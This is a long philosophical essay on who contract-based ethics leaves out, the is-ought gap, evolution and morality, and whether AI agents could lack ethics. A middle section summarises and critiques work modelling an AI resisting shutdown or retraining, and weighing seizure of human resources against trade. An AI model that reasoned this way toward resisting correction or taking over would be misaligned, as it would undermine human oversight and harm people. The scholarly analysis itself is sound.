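### Who is left out

Contractarianism in general has the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parties to the contract must be able to contribute to society's output, or at least threaten its stability, because everyone included must benefit from including the others. This may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Gauthier accepted much of this, and wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit.

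Even useful agents get better terms for what they contribute only if they can refuse to contribute it. A hen is useful to a farmer, but she can't withhold her eggs until she gets more space, and the farmer can take both her and her eggs.

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), criticised theories that picture society as an association of independent equals. Everyone depends on others in infancy, most people do again in illness or old age, and some do all their lives. Their carers also have less bargaining power, because caring leaves them with less time and money. Contractarians therefore cannot treat dependency as a rare exception to be dealt with later.

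Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories conflate two questions: who makes the rules and whom the rules are for. The rules should perhaps protect even a person who could never take part in a negotiation. Nussbaum holds that people with severe impairments are entitled to a life of dignity whether or not anybody benefits from including them. A strict contractarian can answer that she assumes a moral claim that the theory was meant to derive. That is a fair reply, but a contractarian who makes it concedes that the bargain alone does not produce the claim, and most people would regard an ethics without it as badly incomplete.

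People alive now can affect those who will live in 300 years, but future people can do nothing to them in return. Overlap between generations helps a little, because workers can refuse to support pensioners who have ruined the soil, and those workers will later depend on people younger than themselves. But if buried waste will start to leak only after 300 years, everyone who could retaliate against the people burying it will die before the leak, and so has no selfish reason to retaliate.

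### Attempts to bring the weak back in

Rawls's veil of ignorance would protect Little even if he could contribute nothing, because his suffering would count in the choice of rule. Suppose Big and Little have to choose a rule before either knows which of them he will be. If Big leaves Little alone, each gets 1. If Big burns Little alive, Big gets 3 and Little gets −*L*, for an average of (3 − *L*)/2. Both would therefore forbid burning if *L* is more than 1, and being burned alive is surely worse than losing one happy day.

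But the real Big knows who he is. He has no reason to follow a rule he would have chosen without knowing who he was, unless he already thinks it wrong to exploit his luck in being strong, which is a moral premise. Deciding who might be behind the veil takes a second moral premise. Whether the rule protects hens depends on whether Big must imagine that he could have been a hen or only that he could have been a different rational adult.

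Another proposal is to appoint trustees. T. M. Scanlon, who bases our duties to one another on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, considered in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) whether a trustee might raise objections on behalf of animals. Among self-interested bargainers, however, a trustee with only a hen's bargaining power has nothing to bargain with. A trustee with independent power can protect the hen, as parents protect a disabled child, but this protection depends on the trustee's concern. An orphan whom nobody cares about would not have it. Requiring a trustee for every weak creature would solve this problem, but the requirement assumes that the creature's interests matter.

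Uncertainty about the future can give a strong agent a reason to protect weak ones without any moral premise. Suppose Big gains the equivalent of 2 happy days by burning Little, who is useless to him. Suppose also that Big has a 5 per cent chance of becoming equally helpless one day, and that if others then treated him as he treats Little, he would lose the equivalent of 100 happy days. His expected loss is 5 days, which is more than the 2 he gains, so he would do better under a rule that protects the helpless, as long as everybody keeps it. For Big to have a reason to keep it himself, others must find out what he did to Little and treat him accordingly later.

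The risk of becoming weak gives selfish people a good reason to support hospitals, disability insurance and care for the old. It gives them much less reason to help people who are disabled from birth, and none to help hens, because no healthy adult is at risk of becoming either. It also gives little protection against an agent that is confident of staying strong.

A stronger third party might punish Big for what he did. An agent might then treat the weak well, without any moral premise, in case somebody more powerful was watching. One reason for the third party to punish cruelty to the weak is that it may show how Big would treat the third party if he became the stronger of the two. That inference is sometimes sensible, but people who eat factory-farmed chicken still keep their promises to each other, and colonists could deal honestly with other Europeans. A group of strong agents could instead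 judge its members only by how they treat one another. In the models of reputation, a stable judging rule could approve of many kinds of conduct, so fear of a judge protects the weak only if the judge happens to care about them. The strongest agent has no judge to fear, though it may not know that it is the strongest.

Finally, one can say that agreement covers only part of morality. Scanlon takes this view, and Hume's division between justice and humanity is similar. Big then owes Little no share of any joint product but must not burn him, because that would be cruel. This seems the most plausible account of what people owe to animals. It also gives up on deriving all of ethics from what agents gain by dealing with each other, since the reason against cruelty does not depend on those gains.

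### Legal rights for AI systems

People usually discuss exclusion from the perspective of the stronger party, but humans might become the weaker party to much more capable AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems legal rights to avoid conflict with them. Their argument concerns AI of moderate power, which has some chance of escaping human control but would face a real risk in an all-out conflict. They also assume that the AI has different goals from humans and can anticipate what humans will do.

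Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner has good reason to switch off or retrain a system that shares only some of the owner's goals, and the system has reason to prevent this, because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. Salib and Goldstein call such moves by either side attacks. They assume that an attack aims to disable the other side permanently, since a half-defeated opponent could strike back. The AI's payoff comes first:

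| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment makes no difference, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough on its own to prevent conflict. In their example, an AI with this right would get a payoff of 1,500 by working for humans who exploit it and 1,000 by attacking them, so it would obey. But if the payoff for obeying were a little under 1,000, it would attack. Humans could also withdraw the right whenever that suited them, and the AI would know this.

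"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. Humans and AIs could not just sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make many small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If both sides gain 3 from every exchange, each will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

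Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. This is true only if the discount is very slight. If each exchange has a chance *w* of being followed by another, trade is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 99.94 per cent. Below that, no number of planned exchanges is enough. The figures are illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would lower the threshold.

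Trust also matters, because Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will not attack before it chooses trade over attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it need only be about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein think that passing a law would help by showing the AI that humans intend to trade.

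There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one side have wiped out the other easily and without consequences, so we can infer little from these findings about extreme inequality of power.

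Their proposal does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, which they consider an advantage because behaviour is easier to observe than consciousness. They add that people have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, and give factory farming as an example. By the same reasoning, a machine that feels nothing would receive property while a suffering hen would not, which shows how far safety can diverge from moral concern.

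### Trading or taking

Humans would need something to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might have it even if AI became better at every task. Suppose Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of work, so she is better off paying Betty $300 to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI devoted to finding prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its computers because its own time would be more valuable spent finding primes. Salib and Goldstein concede that the comparison is imperfect, since an AI can copy itself and so may never run short of time.

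Comparative advantage explains why two owners gain by trading, but it assumes that each will keep what they own. Alice pays Betty because she cannot just take Betty's house and savings. Suppose that each year a person's work is worth 10 to an AI after wages, while the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 50 to the AI if it used them itself. The AI then does better by taking them, unless doing so costs it more than 40 a year.

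Being rich and useful can even make an agent a target. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition went after the wealthiest Jewish merchants, although driving merchants away damaged Portugal's trade. They use the case to show why contract rights are worth little without protection from violence. It also shows that a powerful enough institution may ignore the gains from trade.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would do better by seizure than by trade if humans had nothing left to offer, or if it could defeat them with almost no loss to itself. They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do the latter. It would need cheap weapons that killed people but spared everything else of value, and it would have to use them before humans could destroy those things out of spite. Their argument that peace could last well after AI overtakes humans in ability is reasonable,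 but it relies on the damage humans could do as well as on what they could sell.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also leaves open what sort of peace humans would get. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40 per cent from fighting and prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent, it would expect about 98 per cent from fighting and would reject any settlement that left humans more than about 2 per cent. If its advantage were still growing, it would soon have reason to demand more, and humans who foresaw this might prefer to attack early. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AI systems a right to improve themselves.

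### Capability without cooperation

Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability alone is unlikely to lead AI systems to cooperate. Developers usually train and test these systems against data and benchmarks that do not react to them, but deployed systems face people, institutions and other programs that do. They imagine competing booking programs that make phantom reservations for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and eventually restaurants that are officially full have empty tables. Each program does its job well, and greater capability could make matters worse by letting each exploit the others faster.

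They also argue that competition cannot be relied on to select cooperative AI, because the conditions for reciprocity and reputation break down once developers deploy AI. AI systems often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain a system or release it under another name. Developers can also change a system within days, while laws and customs take months or years to catch up.

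The paper argues for a position and reports no experiment, so it gives grounds for doubt but no measured probability. Its main argument is also strongest when others can resist. Trivedi and colleagues call one-sided exploitation self-undermining because its victims adapt until it stops working. Restaurants can overbook and customers can leave, but Hume's creatures could not respond in such ways. If people were that weak, an AI's exploitation of them could keep working, and the AI would have even less reason to cooperate.

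Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, agree that humans could not enforce an equilibrium on an AI that had surpassed them. They discuss a proposal by Totschnig, who models humans and AI as players in a stag hunt and concludes that humans should surrender first if the AI is likely enough to be cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic. They hope that human creativity and unpredictability would give an AI reasons to keep dealing with people, and they would raise AI systems somewhat as parents raise children, gradually handing over control so that the systems develop their own norms. Creativity and unpredictability are still things humans offer the AI, so they protect humans only while the AI stays interested. Norms that the AI held for their own sake could protect humans for longer, but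 those would come from its upbringing, not from the balance of power between the two sides.

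## Whether stable behaviour can become obligation

If reciprocity, reputation or a careful upbringing worked perfectly, interacting agents would always cooperate. They would behave ethically, and some might care about each other. It would still be unclear whether any of them had a duty to cooperate, and therefore whether one who stopped would be doing something wrong.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume remarked in the *Treatise* that writers on morality begin by describing how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. He thought they should justify this change, because it is hard to see how an "ought" could follow from statements that contain none.

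The same gap exists between an equilibrium and a duty. Suppose A and B keep playing the running example, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and each will cooperate until the other defects. A then does better by cooperating. To conclude that A *ought* to cooperate, we need another premise, the obvious one being that agents ought to do whatever serves them best by their own ranking. But if the chance of another round drops to 30 per cent, the same premise implies that A ought to defect. This "ought" is advice on how A can get what it wants. Duties are usually thought to be less changeable. For example, a borrower still owes a debt when the lender is about to emigrate.

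Stability alone does not seem enough to make a pattern of behaviour binding, since mutual defection is stable too, as are very lopsided divisions and a rule that everyone repaint their door each month. We could reasonably say that only stable patterns that benefit everyone create duties, but that is a moral principle and does not follow from the game.

*Evolution and Ethics* tries to use biology to get from behaviour to obligation. It argues that chemistry involves no goals, whereas evolved organisms act as if they had them, so some kind of "ought" must appear between the two. The essay compares this to an engineer saying that a bridge ought to have a certain kind of beam, meaning that it may fall down otherwise. It concedes that this leaves out the authority people often have in mind when they say "ought", but sets that question aside, even though that authority is what distinguishes an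 obligation from good engineering advice.

The philosopher John Searle offered a more direct derivation in 1964. Jones tells Smith that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars. So Jones has made a promise, anyone who makes a promise takes on an obligation, and therefore Jones ought to pay. Each step seems to follow from what the words mean. But an anthropologist could accept all of this as a report of what the rules of promising require, without thinking that anyone has to follow them. She could report in the same way that the rules of chess require a bishop to stay on squares of one colour. Any norm creates an "ought" of this sort, including a cartel's norm against cutting prices.

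### The wrong kind of reason

Even if a defender of the derivation could show that ethical behaviour always benefits the agent, that benefit might be the wrong reason to behave ethically. The philosopher who imagined Big and Little also describes a bored egoist who finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. If morality rests on mutual advantage, as Gauthier argued in 1986, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, because he would have done better as the sort of person others want to cooperate with. His mistake is like saving too little for retirement. On this view, the homeless man's injuries matter only because they explain why the homeless man would have insisted on a rule against beatings.

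Most people would say the beating was wrong because of what it did to the man. They would also blame the egoist and expect him to feel guilty. People don't usually react that way to somebody with a small pension. If a useful but unfeeling machine strongly preferred that nobody take sweets into a certain patch of desert, the egoist would have the same kind of reason to leave his sweets at home as he has not to beat people up.

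The philosopher who devised the example once thought this objection more or less decisive, but now finds it less so. Gauthier can agree that anyone who cares about the homeless man has a direct reason to leave him alone. But his theory is meant to persuade people who don't care, and any argument that could persuade an agent interested only in paperclips must eventually appeal to that interest.

This defence seems fair, but it leaves an awkward choice between two kinds of reason. The man's suffering is the right kind, but it moves only people who already care about him. Self-interest can move the egoist too, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the beating. We could avoid the choice only if the man's suffering gave the egoist a reason to stop, whether or not he cared about the man.

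### Whether evolution undermines moral facts

Moral realists believe that there are such reasons. Realism, in this debate, is the view that some facts about what is good, or what anyone ought to do, do not depend on anyone's attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that realists cannot explain how evolved creatures would come to know these facts.

Street starts from judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that we should return favours and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. A creature that made the opposite judgements would attack its offspring and reward its enemies, and would leave few descendants. Street argues that selection shaped our judgements indirectly, through simpler tendencies such as a pull towards feeding one's young. People share these tendencies with other animals, and the tendencies influence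 what people later judge on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human moral codes would probably be very different.

Realists must then explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral facts. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed people's values about as wind and tides push a drifting boat, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those values had ended up near the truth. Careful reflection would not solve the problem, because people can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, which evolution has also influenced.

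If there is a relation, it is natural to suggest that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. An animal that notices a fire can avoid being burned, but a moral fact poses no such danger, so it is much less obvious how noticing one would help. A simpler explanation is that certain judgements led our ancestors to act in ways that left more offspring, whether or not the judgements were true. This also explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse. Realists can hardly say that this tendency spread because it was correct, since many people now consider it a mistake.

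Street concludes that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who value things. She warns that the evolutionary details are speculative, but her argument still challenges any attempt to derive obligations that are independent of what agents care about. Models of kin selection and reciprocity are the kind of explanation she prefers, and the better they explain why people believe they should return favours, the less that belief counts as evidence of an independent duty to return them.

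Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, defends realism by explaining how moral beliefs could match moral facts even if neither causes the other. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) calls this a third-factor explanation, and in Enoch's version the third factor is survival. Selection pushes creatures towards beliefs that help them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, selection will therefore tend to push them towards valuing things that are good, even if their ancestors never detected any moral facts.

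The obvious objection to Enoch's reply is that it assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. His defenders can answer that nobody could show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of their senses. But we can explain how accurate eyesight keeps animals alive without assuming any view about morality. Enoch's strategy also seems too easy to copy. If cuckoos could reason about ethics, they could start from the premise that pushing other birds' eggs out of the nest is good, and conclude that evolution had made their values accurate. Enoch's reply has some value because it shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it will not persuade anybody who doubts that there are independent moral facts.

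### Ethics as a solution to problems of cooperation

Naturalists who want moral facts without this difficulty can look for them in social life. Philip Kitcher argues in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that ethics is something like a technology. Our ancestors cared about each other enough to live in groups but not enough to live in them peacefully, so they worked out rules to make up for what Kitcher calls altruism failures, such as a hunter eating his fill while a companion starves. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, ethics makes progress when it better performs this original function and others that arise along the way. Moral truth then depends on progress. As the London Review of Books' review summarises it, a moral belief is true if it lasts as human beings and their cultures evolve.

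Sterelny and Fraser propose in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the conditions that support or undermine it. On their view, true moral beliefs help people succeed in their dealings with others, so selection could have favoured people who had them. This answers Street's question about how moral knowledge could be useful. But Sterelny and Fraser think it only partly vindicates morality, because selection for true beliefs is just one part of morality's history.

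These accounts help us understand why ethics exists and how one moral code could be better than another. They are less successful at giving someone who gains by defecting a reason to cooperate. Suppose B has received A's help, will never see A again, and can get a payoff of 3 by breaking a promise or 2 by keeping it. If we explain that rules about promises exist to prevent people from doing this, B can agree and still see no reason in that explanation to keep the promise.

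A naturalist can reply that the rest of us have excellent reasons to hold B to the rule, and that we have no further standpoint from which to ask whether it binds him. That may be right, but then the rule expresses what others need from B. Evolving Thoughts' *Morality and Evolution 2* similarly objects that Sterelny and Fraser's facts show what benefits social animals like humans, whereas cooperation might reduce the chances of leaving offspring for intelligent reptiles with little social life.

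It is also hard to say which problem ethics exists to solve. Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, objects that Kitcher sometimes describes its function as remedying altruism failures to avoid their social costs, and sometimes as remedying them whether or not they have social costs. On the first account, ethics has nothing to remedy in the case of Hume's weak creatures, because their masters' failure to care about them causes no unrest. On the second, ethics would protect them, but it is less clear why a practice that began as a way of keeping the peace should have that function. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) also doubt Kitcher's history. They suggest that ethics arose from solutions to other, equally fundamental problems, which people had to solve long before the date he gives.

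Even if everyone in one community agreed on a function, another community with a different one could disagree in practice without making any factual mistake. In the contrite communities described earlier, an agent in disgrace regains its good name by cooperating, while in the petulant ones it does so by defecting. If each community uses "ought" for whatever its own system prescribes, both can speak truly, and the facts they describe may not depend on what anyone thinks of them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives this kind of reply to Street. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts the reply but points out that a visitor who knew both sets of facts would still have to decide whether to cooperate. He thinks knowing any moral fact would likewise leave open what to do, even if it were one of the independent moral facts that Enoch believes in. In his view,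 only something like an intention or commitment can settle that question, rather than further knowledge.

### What if everyone did that?

Another way to reach B is to argue that he already has the necessary commitment, just by being an agent among other agents. The LessWrong essay on morality as cooperation contains a simple version. Its agents judge an action in three stages:

1. An agent asks whether the action is good or bad for itself. The murder of a competitor might be good for it, and the murder of a trading partner bad.
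2. It generalises to a rule of thumb, for example that murder tends to be bad for it because murder disrupts trade.
3. It imagines that everyone could act this way, and asks whether that would help or hinder agents in general.

The first two stages concern only the agent's own interests. The third replaces "good for me" with "good for the group". The essay acknowledges this change and credits it to Kant, but gives a selfish agent no reason to make it. The essay does suggest that other agents will more readily agree to a code that benefits them. This gives an agent a reason to propose such a code when it needs their agreement, but no reason to follow the code when unobserved, or to offer it to agents whose agreement it doesn't need.

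The essay also calls a code that permits killing and subjugating others logically inconsistent. But an agent that wants to kill and not be killed does not contradict itself. It can even state its policy as a rule for everyone, such as "let the strong do as they please", and a strong enough agent might be happy for everyone to follow it. Imagining everyone following a policy rules it out only if the agent would dislike the result or already thinks that other agents' dislike of it matters.

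Alan Gewirth tried to show in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that an agent would contradict itself by ignoring the rights of others. The argument proceeds from the agent's own point of view:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, at least good enough to pursue.
3. I could not pursue this purpose, or any other, without some freedom and well-being.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
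5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
6. My basis for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

If Gewirth's argument works, Big must respect Little's rights because Little is an agent with purposes, even if Little has nothing to offer. Bargaining could not establish this obligation. The argument needs no premise about sympathy and places no limits on what agents want.

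The disputed move is from step 4, which is about what I need, to step 5, which is about what other people ought to do. Gewirth argued that if I denied having the right, I would have to accept that others may take my freedom away, which conflicts with thinking that I must have it. But "may" is ambiguous here. I can think that no rule forbids others to interfere with me and still try to stop them. A chess player needs to keep her king safe and does all she can to protect it, but she does not think her opponent ought to stop attacking it. Freedom matters much more than a chess game, but needing something more badly does not turn the need into a right. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right also presupposes socially established rules, which not every human society has had.

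Without step 5, the last step shows only that every agent has reason to want its own freedom. In the running example, A has reason to want B to cooperate, and by the same reasoning B has reason to want A to cooperate. Both can accept this and still defect. Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth's argument against many objections in a 1991 book, but most philosophers still think it fails around this point.

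### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Christine Korsgaard thinks the difficulty comes from treating reasons as private. If my needs gave reasons only to me and yours only to you, no argument from consistency could show that your needs give me reasons. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could possibly understand, since there would be no difference between using a word correctly and merely seeming to. Korsgaard argues that reasons, too, must by nature be something people can share.

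Korsgaard asks the reader to imagine tormenting a stranger, who says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She thinks you would resent it, not merely dislike it, because you would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would come from your being a person, and the stranger is a person too. In her view, ordinary conversation works similarly. When a teacher and a student arrange a meeting and the student has a class at two, both treat the class as a reason not to meet then.

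This describes well how people on decent terms reason together. However, a reason can be shareable in two senses. Others may be able to understand it, or it may also be a reason for them to act. The comparison with language supports only the first sense. The guard and the thief at the two gates understand each other's reasons completely, and each uses that understanding against the other. Korsgaard needs the second sense, but a tormentor could tell the stranger that he would hate the same treatment and fight back, without ever thinking in terms of resentment.

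In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Emmanuel Levinas described meeting another person face to face as already an ethical event, and he did not try to derive its demand from anything else. I encounter a prohibition on killing in the other person's exposed, defenceless face before I have considered what I might gain or lose. Of all the arguments here, this comes closest to the claim that ethics follows from the mere presence of others. Bargaining theories give most weight to those with the power to help or harm me, whereas Levinas's examples are people with little power, such as the stranger, the widow and the orphan. I am responsible for them whether or not they will ever be responsible for me. When a third person arrives, I have to compare the two people's claims, and Levinas traced justice and institutions to that need.

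Levinas knew that people commit murder, and meant only that the prohibition is ethically binding. This makes his claim hard to test. Many readers recognise the experience he describes, but Street could explain it as an evolved response to human faces, and Levinas offers no argument to someone who feels nothing of the kind. He was also unsure how far the demand extends. When an interviewer asked him about animals, he said he did not know whether a snake has a face. A theory that begins with perceiving another should ideally specify which others count.

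### Agents and shmagents

Gewirth and Korsgaard try to show that one cannot be an agent without accepting certain norms, a strategy called constitutivism. Korsgaard argues that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, and that doing this well requires principles one could will for everybody. The strategy is attractive because an egoist could not escape the norms by having unusual desires.

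Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care about being an agent. The rules of chess set out how to win, but they give someone a reason to act only if that person has a reason to play. A player in a building that is about to collapse should leave. Enoch imagines a sceptic who says the same about agency. If action requires aiming at self-constitution, the sceptic is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. To answer this sceptic, constitutivists would need a reason to be an agent that does not come from the norms of agency.

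Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside it to ask whether to take part. Chess players can stop playing and consider whether to continue. But considering whether to do something and asking for reasons are themselves exercises of agency, so a sceptic who demands a reason to be an agent is already one. Ferrero argues that even a person deciding whether to die is weighing reasons, and must go on acting as an agent long enough to carry out the decision.

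Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks this reply emphasises the wrong thing, because agency is easy to escape, for instance by falling asleep. I can deliberately give it up only by acting, but I can also leave my office only by doing something in it, and my office is not inescapable. Silverstein argues instead that reasons exist only for beings that can reason about what to do. An agent can sensibly ask whether to have a general anaesthetic, and can answer by applying the norms of agency. A squirrel has no reasons to become an agent or to remain a squirrel, so constitutivists have no further question to answer. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, similarly argues that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents.

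The appeal to inescapability did not satisfy Enoch. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, quotes his later response that "You inescapably φ" supports "You should φ" no better than "You actually φ" does, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains. Enoch also points out that catching the sceptic in a contradiction does not solve the problem, because the sceptic is only a device for raising it. Leffler thinks constitutivists can withstand these replies, because they may use inescapability only to block the sceptic's question and explain the authority of norms in some other way. He is more worried by shmagents that are sophisticated enough to have practical reasons but lack whatever features a constitutivist theory uses to explain norms.

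Big seems to be a case of this kind. He can plan, compare his options and explain to anyone who asks why he burned Little. If respect for others is part of what makes someone an agent, then Big is a shmagent. If it is not, he can be an agent without respecting others. Constitutivists would answer that Big is an agent who violates his own commitments, just as someone can play chess badly and still be playing chess. That is possible, but they must then show that Big has those commitments, and attempts to show this rely on Gewirth's fifth step or on Korsgaard's claim that reasons are shared. The reply to Enoch may therefore succeed without helping to show that Big has a duty. Ferrero defends only the inescapability of agency and leaves open whether moral norms follow from it.

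Constitutivists also use "agent" more narrowly than the derivation does. Ferrero means a being that can act on its appreciation of reasons and can ask for and give reasons. In the derivation's broader sense, a simple chess program is an agent, although it never asks whether it has a reason to play. On Silverstein's view, such a program has no reasons, and so no obligations, however many other agents it interacts with.

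## Whether an artificial agent could lack ethics entirely

A program without obligations might still have ethics in some other sense. People who wonder whether a machine could have no ethics at all may mean any of four things:

| What the agent might lack | How one could tell |
|---|---|
| Any weight for others' interests | Its choices stay the same however much others stand to gain or lose |
| Norms | It would act the same way even if nobody had ever reacted to such behaviour |
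| Concern for others | It helps others only as a means to something else |
| A grasp of moral ideas | It cannot tell cruelty from clumsiness, or a promise from a prediction |

An agent can lack some of these without lacking the rest. The price-setting algorithms that punished undercutting followed a norm but gave their customers' interests no weight. A shopkeeper who is honest only to keep regular customers gives weight to their interests without being concerned for them. A dog may be concerned about a crying child but have no grasp of moral ideas.

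### Whether every agent has an implicit ethics

It is tempting to say that no agent that affects others could lack ethics, because its choices always rank outcomes for them. Suppose a courier robot can take a fast road in 10 minutes, waking 50 households, or a quiet road in 11 minutes, waking nobody. We can describe it as minimising

minutes + *k* × households woken

where *k* is the weight it gives to a household's sleep. The fast road scores 10 + 50*k* and the quiet road scores 11, so a robot that takes the fast road must have a *k* below 0.02. On this view, that number is part of the robot's implicit ethics.

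But *k* could also be zero, or even negative if the robot liked waking people. If any value of *k* counts as an ethics, every agent has one by definition, and knowing this tells us nothing about how an agent will behave. The claim says more if *k* has to be above zero, but then it is false of some agents. If the robot still takes the fast road when it would wake 5,000 households, or 5 million, it probably gives their sleep no weight. (The claim is still a useful reminder to designers, since a designer who never thinks about the neighbours has in effect set *k* to zero.)

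The philosopher James Moor uses "implicit" more strictly. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes these classes:

- *Ethical impact agents* have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
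- *Explicit ethical agents* can work out what they should do in many kinds of situation, even when principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents* can also make ethical judgements, and have consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things. Normal adults are the main example.

The courier with a *k* of zero is only an ethical impact agent. Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. That seems right about the watch, which doesn't choose anything, but the courier compares its options.

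Raising *k* to 0.1 would send the courier down the quiet road, but it still wouldn't understand why people need sleep. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) similarly classes a machine that is given a table of moral scores and picks the highest as an implicit ethical agent. It says a person who tries to apply utilitarianism and miscalculates can still be an explicit one. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), however, accepts that the difference is sometimes only a matter of degree.

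Moor's classes leave out concern for others. Big, who happily burned Little alive for three days, is conscious, chooses freely and may fully understand what people mean by "wrong". He could be a full ethical agent and still care only about himself. A simple machine like the courier can lack ethics in all four senses, so the dispute is over whether a highly intelligent machine could be as indifferent as Big.

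### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an artificial agent could lack ethics entirely. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine might be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

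In the running example, suppose a program looks up the payoffs for each choice and picks the one that best serves its goal. If its goal is a high payoff for itself, it defects. If its goal is a high total, it cooperates, and if its goal is a low payoff for the other agent, it defects again. The search is the same each time, and a better search would work equally well for all three goals.

Bostrom finds some support for his thesis in Hume, who thought that a belief, such as the belief that an act is right, cannot motivate anyone without a desire. But he argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely capable without acquiring the kind of beliefs that motivate.

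Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents could have almost any goal, except goals that limit intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is would accomplish little.

His first example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Its goal can be changed by redefining the reward, without altering the rest of the design. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it. Armstrong therefore imagines giving such an agent some goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the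 same goal. Anyone who thinks no intelligent machine could have this goal must expect the agent to fail, and must also expect a determined society with a million years to work on the problem to fail.

This argument shows how much a critic has to deny, but it does not prove that the designer would succeed. Even a perfect designer would face any hidden obstacle to combining intelligence with a certain goal. Armstrong accepts that his arguments fall short of proof for machines that people could actually build.

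Armstrong's argument about oracles is more persuasive. An oracle is a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build one, an agent with any goal could ask it which action would best achieve that goal, and the two together would make a highly intelligent agent with that goal. To avoid this conclusion, a critic must say that nobody could build a good general forecaster, or that its forecasts would work only for people with decent aims.

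### Whether moral argument could compel a machine

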